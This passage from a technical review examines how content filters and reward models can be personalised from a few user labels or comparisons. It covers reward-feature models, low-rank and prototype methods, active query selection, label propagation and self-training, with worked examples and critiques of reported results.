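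*Agile Deliberation* searches for borderline cases by their meaning instead of using ordinary uncertainty sampling, because a prompted model's confidence is a poor guide to which images people find ambiguous. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) keeps a version of uncertainty sampling for text. It classifies each comment five times, in batches with shuffled order, and asks the user about comments that get different answers.

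Gajewska and colleagues tested personal hate-speech filters with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They took 100 annotators from an existing dataset, with 10 to 25 labels each, and built a profile for each annotator. A profile consists mainly of thresholds for ten aspects of a comment, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. They scored the filters by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and neutral comments. A filter with one rule for everybody reached 61.8 per cent. Adding the profiles raised this to 74.5 per cent, and splitting the analysis between several prompted "experts" raised it to 81.5 per cent.

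These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tested the filters on 1,702 labels, or 17 per person, which seems to include the labels they had used to build the profiles. In a separate test, they built profiles from each person's first few labels and tested them on the rest. The personal filters beat the universal one when the profiles used two or more labels. The best version caught 750 of the 752 comments that its users considered hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 that they considered neutral.

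None of these experiments repeats the three-way comparison of labels, rules and prompts, so the best evidence still comes from a 2023 language model and one simple classifier. Newer models or embeddings could change the size of the gap.

### How much a few dozen labels can show

A user supplies few seed examples compared with the thousands of numbers that describe each one, so a classifier can fit them far too easily. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points however they are labelled, provided that they don't lie in a row. With four points it can fail, for example when two opposite corners of a square are labelled "keep" and the other two "remove".

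Xu and colleagues used embeddings with 4,096 dimensions, in which a plane can separate up to 4,097 points however they are labelled, provided the points have no special alignments, such as three in a row. The plane has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, and 50 labels impose only 50 conditions on them. There are about a million billion ways to label 50 comments "keep" or "remove", and some plane fits each of them perfectly. Because this is true even of labels chosen by tossing a coin, a perfect fit to the seed examples doesn't show that the classifier has learned the user's preferences.

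Personal classifiers can still work because embeddings place similar comments close together and the fitting procedure usually penalises large weights, which favours simpler patterns. But the user also has to label comments outside the seed examples, because only those can be used to test whether the classifier has learned the user's standard.

If a filter is right on 80 of 100 test comments, the standard error of its accuracy is

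√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 8 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 72 to 88 per cent. With 20 test labels the margin is about 18 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes more than 1,500 labels. Recall is harder to measure because it depends only on the unwanted comments. If there are 35 of these, a recall of 80 per cent has a margin of 13 points. Wang and colleagues could detect differences between methods because they averaged over 37 people, but one person with 100 test labels can't tell whether a change that raised accuracy from 77 to 80 per cent was a real improvement.

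Unwanted comments are also much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. *Promptimizer* cites an estimate that hate speech makes up less than 2 per cent of posts on Twitter, so a random batch of 50 would usually contain at most one. If filter B from the earlier example ran on 1,000 posts, 20 of them unwanted, with the same error rates, it would remove 16 of the unwanted posts and 241 others. Its precision would fall from 64 to 6 per cent. The real figure would probably be better, since most everyday posts are easier to recognise as harmless than comments on gun control, but a test set that is half toxic can make a filter look much more usable than it is.

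How many labels a user needs depends on how much the classifier has to learn. Dutta and colleagues trained a 2023 language model on 50 to 400 labelled comments from ten annotators, and concluded that an annotator's perspective is hard to learn from fewer than about 100 examples. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) reports a modest average macro-F1 of 0.63 for harmful-content filters trained separately for each server of Mastodon, a decentralised social network. The profiles of Gajewska and colleagues were useful after two labels, but they started from the population's median thresholds and adjusted only a few numbers. Models that predict many annotators through shared parameters also need fewer labels from each one, but they are no longer fully separate.

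### Users who change their minds

All of this assumes that the user's labels are right. Suppose that one label in ten departs from the user's settled view, through haste or a passing mood. A perfect filter would then score 90 per cent on the test set. One that matches the settled view 80 per cent of the time would score

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

because it sometimes agrees with the user's mistakes. Uncertainty sampling can make the seed examples worse in this respect, since comments that are hard for the classifier are often hard for the user as well.

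Inconsistent labels are not always mistakes, because people often begin with a vague idea of what they want to hide and work out the details as they see more examples. The simplest remedy is to let them relabel. Wang and colleagues' labelling system let participants review the comments they had marked for removal, and a participant in the *Promptimizer* experiment changed several labels after realising that the filter should not have caught those comments.

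Relabelling takes effort, and people may not notice that their preferences have changed. Gajewska and colleagues' system therefore gives old labels less weight over time. When a user flags a comment that is milder than their current threshold for insults, the threshold moves towards that comment, by about 30 per cent of the distance for a new user and 10 per cent for someone with 100 labels. After 20 further moves of 10 per cent, the earlier threshold contributes only 12 per cent of the current one. The method follows gradual changes without asking the user anything, but it treats a careless click the same as a change of mind.

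Another remedy combines examples with written criteria. In the *Promptimizer* system, the user gives a short description and labels 20 comments, and a language model turns these into criteria for what to catch and what to leave. The user can then pick out a mistake, explain it and choose between suggested changes to the criteria. Sixteen people tried this, again with the 2023 version of GPT-4. Three rounds of changes raised average recall from 51 to 60 per cent and left precision at about 71 per cent. F1 probably rose from 0.57 to 0.64. The paper lists those figures as accuracy and gives F1 as 0.71 and 0.76, but F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, so the two columns have probably been swapped.

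An automatic procedure that refined the prompt from the original labels alone performed about equally well. All 16 participants still preferred to make the changes themselves, though they found it mentally demanding. They valued deciding which mistakes mattered, and they understood the resulting criteria better.

The researchers then gave the system to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators built 41 filters, including one for conspiracy theories on a channel about natural disasters and one for questions about life in a wheelchair. Six of the ten wanted to keep using the system. The trial had no comparison group and relied on the creators' own impressions of accuracy, but it shows a demand for filters that no platform would build for everyone.

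Questions can also help people find out what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light-hearted humour. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview and 29 per cent the one built from their original description. People who got similar guidance in writing instead were almost evenly split between their first and second attempts. This suggests that people need to react to particular cases, not just get general advice to be specific, before they can state their own standard.

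## The case for a shared model with a few parameters per user

A personal classifier has to learn from a few dozen labels both how responses can differ and which of these differences the user cares about. The ways responses can differ are much the same for everybody. People who disagree about whether an answer should be short can still agree on which of two answers is shorter. Developers can therefore use everyone's comparisons to learn which features of a response may matter, and each person's own comparisons only to learn how much each feature matters to them.

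### The reward-feature model

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a simple version of this idea, the reward-feature model. A language model converts a prompt x and a response y into a short list of numbers, φ(x, y), which is the same for every user. Each user has an equally long list of user weights, w. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

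r(x, y) = φ₁(x, y) × w₁ + φ₂(x, y) × w₂ + …

Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality. Response a has the features (0.8, 0.2) and response b has (0.3, 0.9). A user with weights (1, −0.5) likes brevity and mildly dislikes formality. For this user, response a scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 and response b scores 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. The difference is 0.85, so under the Bradley–Terry model the user picks response a 70 per cent of the time. A user with the opposite tastes, (−1, 0.5), picks response a 30 per cent of the time.

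The difference in scores between a and b equals the user's weights multiplied by the difference in features, and the feature difference here is (0.5, −0.7). Adapting the model to a new user is therefore a logistic regression, the same method that fitted the personal comment filter. The inputs are feature differences and the labels are the user's choices. If the weights start at (0, 0), the model predicts that the user is equally likely to pick a or b. When the user picks a, one training step of size 1 moves the weights by half the feature difference, to (0.25, −0.35), and the predicted chance of picking a rises to 59 per cent.

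This kind of problem has no local minima worse than the best solution, so training can't get stuck on a poor one. The size of the weights does need a limit. If some weights predict all of a user's answers correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further, so without a limit the model becomes overconfident after a handful of comparisons.

The developer first fits the features φ and the weights of all the seen users together, which requires an anonymous rater number on each comparison. For an unseen user, the features stay fixed and only the weights change. Thirty-two weights take up 128 bytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for the personal classifier.

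Barreto and colleagues use a guessing game to explain the benefit of knowing the user. A player picks a response, and a randomly chosen user accepts or rejects it. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between short and long answers, a player who always picks the short answer succeeds 57 per cent of the time, while one who learns the user's type first succeeds 97 per cent.

### What the shared features contribute

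To test the model, Barreto and colleagues invented users who each like or dislike 13 properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. They trained the model on about 61,000 pairs of responses ranked by some of these users, then adapted it to 500 others. The model had to learn its own features from the rankings, without being given the 13 properties.

With ten comparisons from each new user, a version with 32 features predicted about 70 per cent of the user's choices. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in training. With 30 comparisons per new user and at least 32 features, it hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied, while the shared model's accuracy dropped. The researchers also used both models to choose among up to 40 responses to each prompt, and the personalised model's lead widened as the number of responses grew.

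Thirty-two weights can fit almost any set of 30 answers perfectly, just as the personal classifier's 4,097 parameters could fit any 50 labels. So the small number of weights can't be the whole reason for the success. The features must already reflect how users differ. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without rater numbers, and refitted its last layer to each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users don't capture the variation between them. However, that layer also has far more than 32 weights, and ten examples may have been too few.

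Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two general-purpose language models from 2024, performed at chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Newer models might do better, and a preference for adverbs is an unusual thing to infer from ten examples.

### More raters or more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can lie from its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who supply n comparisons each, the gap is at most

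(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))]

with probability 1 − δ, where g is ln(2/δ) and losses run from 0 to 1. A measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and B how much people's average losses differ. More comparisons per rater shrink only the term with A. The table gives the bound for 10,000 comparisons, with δ = 0.05 and the illustrative values A = 0.04 and B = 0.01.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Largest gap |
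|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Even unlimited comparisons from the 100 raters would reduce the gap only to 0.042. The formula applies to a model chosen in advance. For a trained model, the bound has an extra term for the model's flexibility but depends on m and n in the same way. Collecting one comparison per rater is still impractical, because it provides almost no information about that rater's own weights.

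The same analysis supports the shared reward model where people agree. If all users have the same preferences, user weights can't improve the best achievable accuracy, and learning them generally requires more comparisons.

### Low-rank bases and prototype users

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model, derived from methods for recommending films and products. Users' scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response. With 1,000 users and 10,000 responses, the table has 10 million cells, nearly all empty. If every row is a mixture of five basic rows, 55,000 numbers determine the whole table: 50,000 scores in the basic rows and five weights for each user. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. A language model can write far too many responses to list as columns, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with functions that compute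 scores from the text.

LoRe differs from the reward-feature model mainly in that its user weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The user with weights (1, −0.5) doesn't fit unless one of the basic functions rewards informality. These constraints limit overfitting, but they also prevent LoRe from representing a taste stronger than the most extreme basic function allows. In training, Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user first, so that people who supply many comparisons don't dominate.

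*PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. In one version, each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This suits people who want a moderate amount of something. For example, someone whose ideal summary has 100 words prefers one of 120 words to one of 60. A single weight on length can't express this, because it makes longer summaries either always better or always worse. A reward-feature model would have to learn an additional feature, such as closeness to 100 words. In PAL's other version, the ideal depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their own formula.

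Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR that replaces the annotators' choices with a rule under which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each unseen user, PAL reached 91.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.3 per cent for an earlier personalised method. The test shows that PAL can place a new user in the right group when there are only two groups, but this task is much easier than predicting annotators' actual choices.

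### Inferring the user, or learning where to start

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. In VPL, a neural network called the encoder reads a user's comparisons and outputs a list of numbers that summarises their preferences, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no weight fitting, but the result depends on how well the encoder learned to summarise people like that user. During training, VPL adds random noise to the summaries so that the reward model also learns to handle summaries that fall between those of the training users. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce a VPL test on new comparisons from users seen in training and got 61.6 per cent with their own model, against a published 61.5 per cent for VPL.

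Group preference optimisation (GPO), also from 2024, removes the separate summary. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes the embeddings of earlier comparisons and predicts the next choice directly. GPO was designed to learn the preferences of groups, but it can treat one user as a group.

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum of shared functions but changes where adaptation begins. Logistic regression run to completion reaches the same result from any starting point. With only a few comparisons, however, it may be better to stop after a single step, and the result then depends heavily on the starting point. Cai and colleagues train the starting point as follows.

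1. For each seen user, the algorithm sets aside 10 per cent of the comparisons for adaptation and 90 per cent for checking.
2. It takes one training step from the common starting weights, using the adaptation set.
3. It measures the adapted model's loss on the checking set.
4. It changes the starting weights and the shared functions to lower this loss across users, then repeats the process.

Step 4 gives more influence to users whom the model still predicts badly. In each batch, a user with the median loss has that loss multiplied by 0.5. The factor is 0.73 for a loss 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for a loss 0.5 below it.

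Cai and colleagues compared the methods on real people's choices. They kept 1,287 PRISM users, with about six conversations each, and the 40 Reddit TL;DR annotators who had labelled the most. They treated half the users as seen and half as unseen. On Reddit TL;DR, each seen user supplied 100 comparisons for training, and each unseen user supplied 50 for adaptation. The table shows pairwise accuracy for unseen users, averaged over 20 random divisions. All these models use embeddings from the same existing reward model, whose own accuracy is in the first row.

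| Model | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

Retraining a shared model on the pooled comparisons added about five points. The best personalised method added another 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TL;DR, and several of the others did worse than the shared model. PAL's result is the most striking because it scored 91.6 per cent on users who followed a rule about length. Meta Reward Modeling gained a little more with embeddings from a newer reward model, but most of the other methods weren't given these. The comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method, so independent benchmarks are better evidence of how the methods rank.

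The starting point for the weights seems to matter most. When Cai and colleagues fitted the weights without learning that starting point, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 63.1 per cent, below the shared model's. Using more than two shared functions brought no clear gain. Barreto and colleagues' invented users needed many more features, perhaps because the researchers built them to differ in 13 independent ways.

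### Reading the weights

A user's weights look easy to inspect. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can represent a criterion people use, and that its weight can show how much a person values that criterion. They also propose adding handmade features for agreed standards such as safety. A developer could then fix the safety weight for everyone and let users adjust the rest, which would preserve some of the control that a shared model offers.

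Learned features don't have names, however, and training doesn't determine a unique set of them. In the example, a model could replace brevity and formality with their sum and their difference. Response a would then have the features (1.0, 0.6), response b would have (1.2, −0.6), and the same user would have weights (0.25, 0.75). The scores are still 0.70 and −0.15, so comparing responses can't show which version is right. The second version gives the user two positive weights, although they dislike formality.

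Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tried to make the shared parts more distinct. Their reward model averages the scores of several small "experts", which a router weights according to the prompt. With ordinary training, the weights were almost equal and the experts' scores were strongly correlated. They then added penalties for using many experts at once, for neglecting some of them and for correlated scores. Afterwards, 85 per cent of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from a single subject area, such as cooking or fiction, up from 61 per cent.

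This lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the same data but made the experts easier to recombine. On a personalisation benchmark called RPR, 50 examples improved accuracy by 25.8 points with the distinct experts and by 9.6 points with the ordinary ones. The names describe only the subjects in which an expert is active, so if a user's model relies on the cooking expert, we still don't know whether the user wants short recipes.

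### Choosing what to ask

A new user will usually answer only a few questions, so the system should choose them carefully. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method for choosing these questions. It searches a fixed pool of candidates for the best response to a single prompt.

1. The system keeps a set of all the user weights that fit the answers so far.
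2. It finds the response that scores highest under the best-fitting weights, then the rival that could beat it by the most under any weights in the set.
3. The user chooses between these two responses.
4. The system discards all weights that predict the opposite choice, and repeats the process until no rival could be much better.

In the two-feature example, a user who picks a over b must have weights for which 0.5w₁ is at least 0.7w₂, so one answer rules out half of the possible directions. This narrows the weights much faster than ordinary logistic regression, which only makes weights that conflict with the answer less likely, but it assumes that every answer is correct. If a user's answers are right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 35 per cent, and one wrong answer can rule out the weights that describe the user best. Pădurean and colleagues defend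 the assumption for short sessions on one task, in which people usually have clear and stable preferences. If no weights fit every answer, the system falls back on those that fit best.

In a test of UserAlign with 960 people, half followed their own tastes and half played a described character. Among those following their own tastes, ten comparisons about food produced an answer that the user preferred to the chatbot's default in 85.8 per cent of sessions. The figure was 76.7 per cent with ten randomly chosen comparisons and 43.8 per cent for an answer picked at random. For images, after 20 comparisons, the figures were 82.4 per cent for UserAlign and 79.2 per cent for random comparisons. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the advantage on images could be due to chance.

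UserAlign learns nothing from other users. It relies on general-purpose embeddings of 64 or 512 numbers and starts over with each question. With shared features, it would have fewer weights to learn, and weights learned on one question could carry over to the next. According to Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues have already combined reward features with this kind of active selection of comparisons.

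### Predicting individual toxicity ratings

Classifiers can share parameters in the same way. Several models from research on toxic comments use one text encoder for all annotators and adjust each prediction with a small amount of information about the annotator. This raises the practical question of whether a system should ask new users who they are or what they think.

In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein predicted each annotator's rating of a comment from the comment itself, the annotator's demographic details, and their answers to a survey about their opinions and experiences online. This improved predictions by 22 per cent over their baseline. The survey answers also reduced the need to collect demographic details.

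*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian et al., 2023) describes a model that learns a list of numbers for each annotator from the labels that person gave. This avoids assumptions about groups, but the model has no list for a new annotator until that person has labelled something.

Jaggi and colleagues combined all three kinds of information in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024). The predictions were about as good when they replaced people's true demographic details with guesses based on the survey. Demographics therefore seem to add little to what people's own answers already reveal. This is consistent with the low agreement Dutta and colleagues found within demographic groups, and it favours asking a new user for a few judgments rather than for their age or ethnicity.

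### Users have to differ in the right ways

Suppose every rater in the training data weights brevity and formality in the proportion 1 to −0.5, though some feel more strongly than others. Their choices then depend on a single quantity, brevity minus half of formality. A model that learns this quantity as its only feature predicts all their choices perfectly, and more comparisons from the same people will never separate brevity from formality. The model can't represent a new user who likes both, with weights (1, 0.5). In general, a model can't learn a feature separately unless users differ on it in a way that affects their choices.

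Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalizes this intuition as a theorem. Kang measures success by regret, the utility a user loses when the system recommends something other than their best response. Kang's condition, decision-relevant user diversity, requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which an error in the features could change some user's best response.

One way to guarantee this is to multiply each user's weights by one another in every combination, average the resulting tables over all users, and check that the average has full rank. With two features, this means that its determinant isn't zero. If all users have weights (1, −0.5), the average is

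| | Brevity | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Formality | −0.5 | 0.25 |

and the determinant is 1 × 0.25 − (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0. If half of the users have weights (1, 0.5) instead, the two off-diagonal entries cancel to 0 and the determinant is 0.25. With ten features, the test requires at least ten users whose weights aren't combinations of one another.

Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, a simple system that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring average regret below ε grows with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in average regret takes about the same number of additional comparisons.

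Kang presents the diversity condition as both necessary and sufficient, but it may not be necessary. The theorems also assume that every user's best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Kang derives the guarantee for fixed datasets from this and other background assumptions, without listing diversity among them, so these assumptions may already exclude the failures that the condition is meant to prevent. The online simulation doesn't test whether the condition is necessary, because Kang ran it on a single population that met the condition. The results also concern a fixed set of users who all keep supplying data, so they don't directly cover a newcomer, whose weights may point in a direction that no earlier user's did.

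### A user outside the learned features

A new user may care mainly about whether an answer cites its sources, while the system measures only brevity and formality. If two answers are equally brief and equally formal, the feature difference is (0, 0) and the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, regardless of the weights or the number of comparisons.

A less obvious failure occurs when the missing feature correlates with a known one. Answers with citations tend to be longer, so this user will often pick the longer answer. Logistic regression then gives brevity a negative weight, and the system recommends long answers, including those without sources. The model's accuracy may even improve, because length predicts some of the user's choices.

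Most of the experiments don't test for this. The 500 unseen users in Barreto and colleagues' experiment had new combinations of tastes, but they judged responses by the same 13 properties as the raters. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the unseen users each followed one of two rules that the model had already learned.

In a further experiment, Barreto and colleagues treated existing reward models as users, eight on one dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. In each round, they trained on all but one of these users and then adapted to the one left out with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the shared model in most rounds. They had removed the pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, which left more room for personalisation. Each reward model also reflects the average opinion of many people, so the one left out probably had much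 in common with the others. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, who differ more, but real individuals are also more likely to care about something that none of the raters did.

Results for the worst-served users can't show how many users the features fail to represent. In Cai and colleagues' PRISM test, the accuracy of Meta Reward Modeling on the worst tenth of unseen users was 37.9 per cent, well below chance. They suggest that such users are hard to learn because their needs are unusual or their feedback is inconsistent. However, each person had only about three conversations in the test set. If everyone had ten test comparisons and the model were right 65 per cent of the time for all of them, luck alone would put the worst tenth at about 37 per cent.

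Developers can widen the set of features by recruiting more varied raters, adding handmade features or, in PAL, adding prototypes. They can also check whether the features fail to capture a particular user's preferences. If accuracy on that user's held-out comparisons levels off well below the user's own consistency, adjusting the weights further probably won't help. A separate classifier may do better once the user has supplied enough labels, because it can use the full embedding, which can still contain information about citations that the shared features left out.

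## Extending a user's few labels to unlabelled data

A user who labels 50 comments still leaves thousands unlabelled. The system has embeddings for all of them, so it can find the ones that resemble the labelled comments. If users tend to label similar comments alike, the system can extend the 50 labels to the rest and train a classifier as though the user had labelled every comment.

### Label propagation

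In *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, Zhu and Ghahramani (2002) proposed a method for extending a few labels to unlabelled data. It treats every item as a node in a graph and joins similar items with edges. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) gives the edge between two items at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/α²), where α controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values on the unlabelled nodes and repeats two steps until the values stop changing.

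1. Every node takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
2. The labelled nodes return to the values that the user gave them.

Without the second step, the user's labels would fade as they spread. Zhu proves that the starting values don't affect the result if every connected part of the graph contains at least one label.

Suppose five comments form a chain in which only adjacent comments are linked, all with equal similarity. A value of 1 means "remove" and 0 means "keep". User A labels comments 1 and 5, and user B labels comments 1 and 3.

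| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 (own label) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 (own label) |
| User B | 0 (own label) | 0.5 | 1 (own label) | 1 | 1 |

For user A, each unlabelled item's value is halfway between the values of its two neighbours. For user B, item 2 has the value 0.5, the average of its neighbours' values of 0 and 1. Item 5's only neighbour is item 4, so the two must have the same value. Item 4 is also the average of items 3 and 5, so items 4 and 5 must both have the same value as item 3, which is 1.

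The developer builds one graph for all users, and only the labels differ between them. A third user who gave the opposite of A's labels would get 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for items 2 to 4, so the graph doesn't favour either side of a disagreement. But the values are a poor measure of how much evidence supports them. Items 4 and 5 get the same value as a comment that B labelled, although B has judged nothing beyond item 3.

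In *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) interpret each unlabelled item's value as the probability that a random walk starting there ends at an item labelled 1. The walker moves from neighbour to neighbour, more often along heavy edges, and stops at the first labelled item it reaches. From item 2 in A's chain, the walker reaches item 1 before item 5 three times out of four.

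The values also minimise the total squared difference between neighbours, weighted by edge. In A's chain, the squares of four steps of 0.25 add up to 0.25, whereas a single jump from 1 to 0 would give 1.

### The similarity assumption

Label propagation assumes that similar items should get the same label, but this only has to hold for close neighbours. Two handwritten 2s can look very different pixel by pixel, but a large pool contains many intermediate 2s, each close to the next, and the label can pass from one to the next. In one of Zhu's examples, 186 points form two intertwined spirals. With only one label on each spiral, label propagation can use the unlabelled points in place of the missing labels and follow both spirals, while giving each point the label of the nearest labelled point fails.

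The assumption fails when the embedding doesn't group comments by the distinction the user cares about. Suppose it groups them mainly by topic, but the user wants to hide sarcasm. If they label a sarcastic comment about football "remove" and a sincere one about gardening "keep", label propagation hides comments about football and keeps comments about gardening, including sarcastic ones. One participant in the content-filter experiment had a similar worry about comments that mentioned Texas. Adding more unlabelled comments doesn't help, because the embedding groups those by topic too. If the user labels sarcastic and sincere comments on both topics, nearby comments receive conflicting labels from their neighbours, and many values end up near 0.5.

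A shared graph therefore limits personalisation much as shared features do. Users can disagree about which groups of comments to hide, but the graph determines the groups.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the graph often doesn't reflect the goal of the classification. They tested this by separating odd from even handwritten digits, where a 3 and a 9 have the same label only because both are odd. They got better results by combining label propagation with an ordinary classifier trained only on the labelled examples. They also adjusted how much each pixel counts towards similarity, choosing the settings that gave the most decisive labels. In a test of distinguishing 1s and 2s with 92 labels, this raised accuracy from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent. But decisive labels aren't necessarily the right ones. If a user wants to separate sarcastic texts from sincere ones, a split by topic, such as football and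 gardening, could easily be more decisive than the split by tone.

*Bootstrapping Conversational Agents With Weak Supervision* (Mallinar, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested a much cruder form of propagation with individual labellers. People searched customer-service logs for messages with a given purpose and labelled about ten of the top 100 results for each search. If more than 60 per cent of these had the same label, the system applied it to the rest of the 100, then reconciled the results of different searches. This increased the average number of labels from 79 to 402. The resulting classifier's precision rose from 4.6 to 19.0 per cent, but its recall fell from 29.7 to 15.3 per cent, and precision varied widely. The participants were following a written description of the purpose, so they had less room for personal taste than someone building their own filter.

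### A few labels in a very large pool

Unlabelled comments are easy to collect, but adding more of them while the number of labels stays fixed can make label propagation worse. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) reports that when labels are very scarce, the values become almost the same everywhere, with sharp spikes at the labelled items. This happens because, with so many items, the random walk takes so long to reach a labelled one that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches. *Consistency of Lipschitz learning with infinite unlabeled data and finite labeled data* (2017) describes the common value as a type of average of the labels.

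The five-item chain doesn't have this problem because it has only one dimension. However many items we insert between A's two labels, the values still fall in even steps from 1 to 0. *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016) finds that the values degenerate whenever p ≤ d, where d is the dimension of the data and p is the power to which the method raises the differences between neighbours. Ordinary label propagation squares these differences, so p is 2 and the values degenerate for data with two or more dimensions, which almost certainly includes comments.

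Raising p prevents the collapse but makes the unlabelled data less useful. As p goes to infinity, the result no longer depends on how the unlabelled items are distributed. The 2016 paper suggests p = d + 1 as a compromise, where d is the true dimension of the data, but d is usually unknown for a collection of comments. *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) changes the edge weights instead, and proves that the values then approach the labels smoothly even with unlimited unlabelled data.

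The order of the values can still be useful when the values themselves are not. When Zhu and colleagues separated 1s from 2s, nearly all the values were close to 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 classified most of the images as 1s. They got much better results by rescaling the values to reflect the expected share of each digit. To do the same, a personal filter would have to use the user's few labels to estimate what share of comments the user wants to hide.

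### Self-training

Self-training extends the user's labels without a graph. The system trains a classifier on those labels and uses it to predict labels, called pseudo-labels, for the unlabelled data. It then adds the most confident pseudo-labels to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats.

In logistic regression, each label changes the model in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 90 per cent chance of removal. Training on a pseudo-label of 0.9 would change nothing, because there would be no gap. Self-training rounds the pseudo-label up to 1, which leaves a gap of 0.1 and makes the classifier more confident. The only information this rounding adds is the assumption that confident predictions are correct.

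If the user would have kept that comment, the next classifier becomes more confident in the mistake and may extend it to similar comments. Zhu notes that a mistake can reinforce itself in this way. The errors all come from the same classifier and tend to fall in the same direction, so combining many pseudo-labels doesn't average them out as it would the errors of careless labellers.

Co-training reduces this risk by using two classifiers with different information. For example, one could use the text of a comment and the other the discussion around it, and each would label comments to train the other. For this to work, each kind of information must be enough on its own to classify the comment, and the two must be independent among comments with the same label. Few personal preferences are likely to meet both conditions.

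Unlabelled comments show what people write, but not what a particular user wants to hide, so every method has to assume some connection between the two. Early methods assumed that all the comments in a cluster belong to the same class. If this is true, a method can find the clusters from the unlabelled comments, and the user needs to label only one comment in each. With ten clusters, ten labels are enough to specify any of the 1,024 possible choices of which clusters to hide, and every other comment takes the label of its cluster. But a user who wants to hide only part of a cluster has to label comments from both parts, however many unlabelled comments are available.

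### From 500 labelled pairs to 50,000

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) applies the general idea to comparisons between chatbot responses. It uses the term "label propagation" loosely, because a classifier assigns the labels and there is no graph.

1. A language model reads a prompt with each of its two responses. The system records the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally, at the last token of each response and just past the middle layer.
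2. The system fits a logistic regression to the activations from 500 labelled pairs, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Researchers call a simple classifier of this kind a linear probe.
3. The probe scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one.
4. The system trains the language model on these pseudo-labels.

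The table shows how often the probe picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from three datasets. The models had not yet had any instruction or preference training. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

HH-RLHF pools the choices of many crowd workers, and the labels in UltraFeedback and Nectar came from GPT-4, so none of these datasets isolates a single user's preferences. The figures therefore measure how well a probe learns a pooled standard from 500 comparisons, which is easier than learning one person's standard from 50.

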